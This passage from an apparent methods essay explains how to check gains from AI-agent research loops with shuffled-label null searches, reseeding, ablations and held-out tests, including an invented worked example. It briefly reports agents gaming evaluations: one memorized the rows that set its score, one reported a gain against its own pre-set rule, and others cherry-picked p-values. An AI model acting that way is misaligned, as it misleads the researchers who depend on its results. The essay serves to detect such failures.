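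A null search for an experiment loop shuffles the labels first and then repeats everything else: building features, searching, choosing the winner and retraining it. If there were nothing real to find, the real search would have at most a one in twenty chance of gaining more than all 19 null searches. A few null searches aren't enough for a formal test, but they still show roughly how large a false gain to expect. The null winner should score at chance on the final test set, and if it does better, the test itself probably has a leak or a bug.

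*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) reports a control of this kind for data analysis. GPT-5.2-Codex answered a research question about each of 11 data sets on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled separately. Its average answers on the shuffled data were between 7 and 32, so it usually leaned toward "no" when there were no relationships to find.

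Some individual answers were still a strong yes. In those cases the agent had misunderstood statistical significance, or had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. On the real data, a single run could produce a yes for any of the 11 data sets, but only five passed both of the study's checks, which required an average above 50 and little overlap with the answers on shuffled data. A sixth, on class sizes and school performance, averaged 56 but overlapped too much. Its average on shuffled data was only 17, so the problem was mainly that the agent's answers varied widely, not that it habitually found patterns in noise.

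A control helps only if its result can overturn the claim. Zhang applied shuffled-label controls to the gains from simulated laboratory loops, and no rule for choosing which conditions to measure first passed them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent planned similar controls, which produced changes as large as those from the real data. A reviewer noticed that the agent had still presented the gain in its draft, ignoring a rule it had written before seeing the results.

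Shuffling labels can also hide the leak it should reveal. If a data set contains copies of the same row and the experimenter shuffles each row's label separately, the copies get different labels, and an agent can no longer exploit them. Giving all copies the same shuffled label preserves the leak. The experimenter also has to recompute any features derived from the labels, such as average house prices by postcode, after the shuffle.

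Even a well-built control measures the false gain only approximately. Sampling error is largest near 50% accuracy, so a shuffled task can overstate how much luck contributes to gains on an easy one. An agent that finds no improvement may also behave differently, for instance by trying more seeds. Negative controls are little help in detecting untuned baselines, gains that fail on other data, or credit given to the wrong change, since all of these involve real differences between models.

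### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an agent tries 200 changes to a small language model and keeps 12. The final recipe scores 0.020 bits per byte better than the baseline on the validation text, where the noise floor is 0.003 bits per byte. The experimenter then trains the baseline and the final recipe with five new seeds each and scores them on the final test text. Later, the experimenter repeats the comparison on a new corpus and with a model four times larger.

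| Comparison | Gain (bits per byte) | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Best run in the search | 0.020 | One trained model scored this much better on the validation text |
| Five new seeds per recipe, final test text | 0.011 (standard error 0.0019) | The recipe is better on this kind of text, at this size and training time |
| New corpus | 0.010 | The gain carries over to at least one other kind of text |
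| Model four times larger | 0.004 | The gain shrinks with size and may disappear |

The gain to report for the original setting is 0.011, with a 95% interval from about 0.007 to 0.015. A placebo search with 200 useless changes would show a gain of about 2.75 × 0.003, or 0.008, so luck could explain most of the 0.009 that disappeared. The agent may also have fitted the recipe to the validation text. To check, the experimenter can also score the ten new models on that text. If the recipe's gain is still larger there than on the test text, the recipe probably suits the validation text in particular.

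Suppose the comparisons on the new corpus and the larger model have the same standard error. The difference between 0.011 and 0.010 is then well within the noise. The larger model's gain of 0.004 is about two standard errors above zero, and by the sample-size formula, detecting a gain of that size reliably would take nine seeds per recipe. The evidence that the gain shrinks with the larger model is stronger, because the drop of 0.007 is 2.6 times its standard error.

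The four numbers don't show which of the 12 changes helped. If all 12 contributed equally, each would be worth 0.0009, and detecting that would take about 170 runs per recipe. Removing six changes at a time would take only five runs per recipe, because the effect to detect would be 0.0055. The numbers also don't rule out that ordinary tuning of the baseline would have produced the same 0.011.

### From symptom to cause

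When a gain fails one of these tests, the failure usually has more than one possible explanation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Other cause with the same symptom | Run that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score rises, test score stays flat | The search kept lucky scores or fitted the validation examples | The test data come from a different source or period | Score both recipes on fresh examples from the validation source. If the gain returns, the sources differ. |
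| Gain vanishes on new seeds | Lucky seed | Scoring error in the winning run | Rescore the saved model. If the high score does not return, it was an error. |
| Gain holds on the test set but not on new entities | The same entities appear in the training and test data | The new entities are harder or different | Split the old data by entity and retrain both recipes. If the gain vanishes there too, it came from the overlap. |
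| Gain holds on one benchmark only | The recipe suits that benchmark's format or subject | The training data contain its questions | Write new questions in the same style. If the gain vanishes, the model had probably seen the old ones. |
| Gain vanishes when someone tunes the baseline | The gain came from tuning | The tuned baseline's score is itself a lucky one | Retrain both with new seeds and score them on unused data. If the gain returns, the baseline had been lucky. |

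When the test score stays flat, a validation gain can come from a lucky run or from memorized validation rows. To check for luck, retrain the recipe with new seeds. If it still scores well on the validation rows but not on fresh rows from the same source, luck in training does not explain the gain. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents ran the same loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One memorized the rows that determined its score, while the other kept its solution general even when that made the score worse.

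Poor performance on new entities can be ambiguous. Zhang's droplet models had an average error of 5.3% when the test rows were a random part of the main table and 11.0% on experiments from other publications. Random splitting may have put very similar experiments in both the training and test sets, or the other laboratories' devices may have been different.

### What the controls cost

In the invented example, the confirmation and the new corpus take ten training runs each. The larger model's ten runs use as much compute as 40 small ones, or 160 if it also trains on four times as much text. Two ablations that each remove six changes add ten more runs in total. Using the lower figure for the larger model, the total is equivalent to 70 small runs, about a third of the compute used by the search. Nineteen null searches would take 3,800 runs. A placebo search can use much less compute, because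 the evaluator can draw its scores from a few dozen saved baseline runs without training anything.

Fa and Culjak argue that agents can try to refute a claim using almost no resources, so researchers no longer have an excuse for omitting such attempts. That is reasonable when the test is another analysis of existing data, but a training run uses the same resources whoever starts it. The number of repeats can depend on how clear the result is. For eight of the 11 data sets in Rewolinski and colleagues' study, five to ten runs led to the same conclusion as all 100 at least 95% of the time, but one borderline case needed nearly all 100.

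Withholding data for testing also leaves less for training. A smaller test set frees some of that data but makes the result noisier, and halving the test set raises the standard error by 41%. After the final test, the experimenter can use the same recipe to train a model on all the data, but no unused data then remain to check that model.

Shin warns that a final test set also becomes less reliable if researchers keep revising their method in response to it. Even without revision, choosing among several recipes by their test scores brings back selection bias. Dividing the test data into sealed portions, one for each study, delays the problem but makes every test noisier. Collecting new data solves it but can be slow. Shin's 36 quarters took nine years to accumulate.

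With a small budget, the first controls to keep are those that need no extra training: an evaluator the agent cannot change, a complete log, a split that keeps related rows together, and a test set held back until the end. The next most valuable control is retraining the winner and the baseline with about five new seeds each, or more if the noise floor is high. Anyone who claims a better method, and not just a better model, should also tune the baseline, if only by random search. One more test can then check what the claim most depends on, such as whether the recipe works on a larger model if it is meant for one. Repeated null searches and single-change ablations can wait, unless the claim is about why the recipe works.
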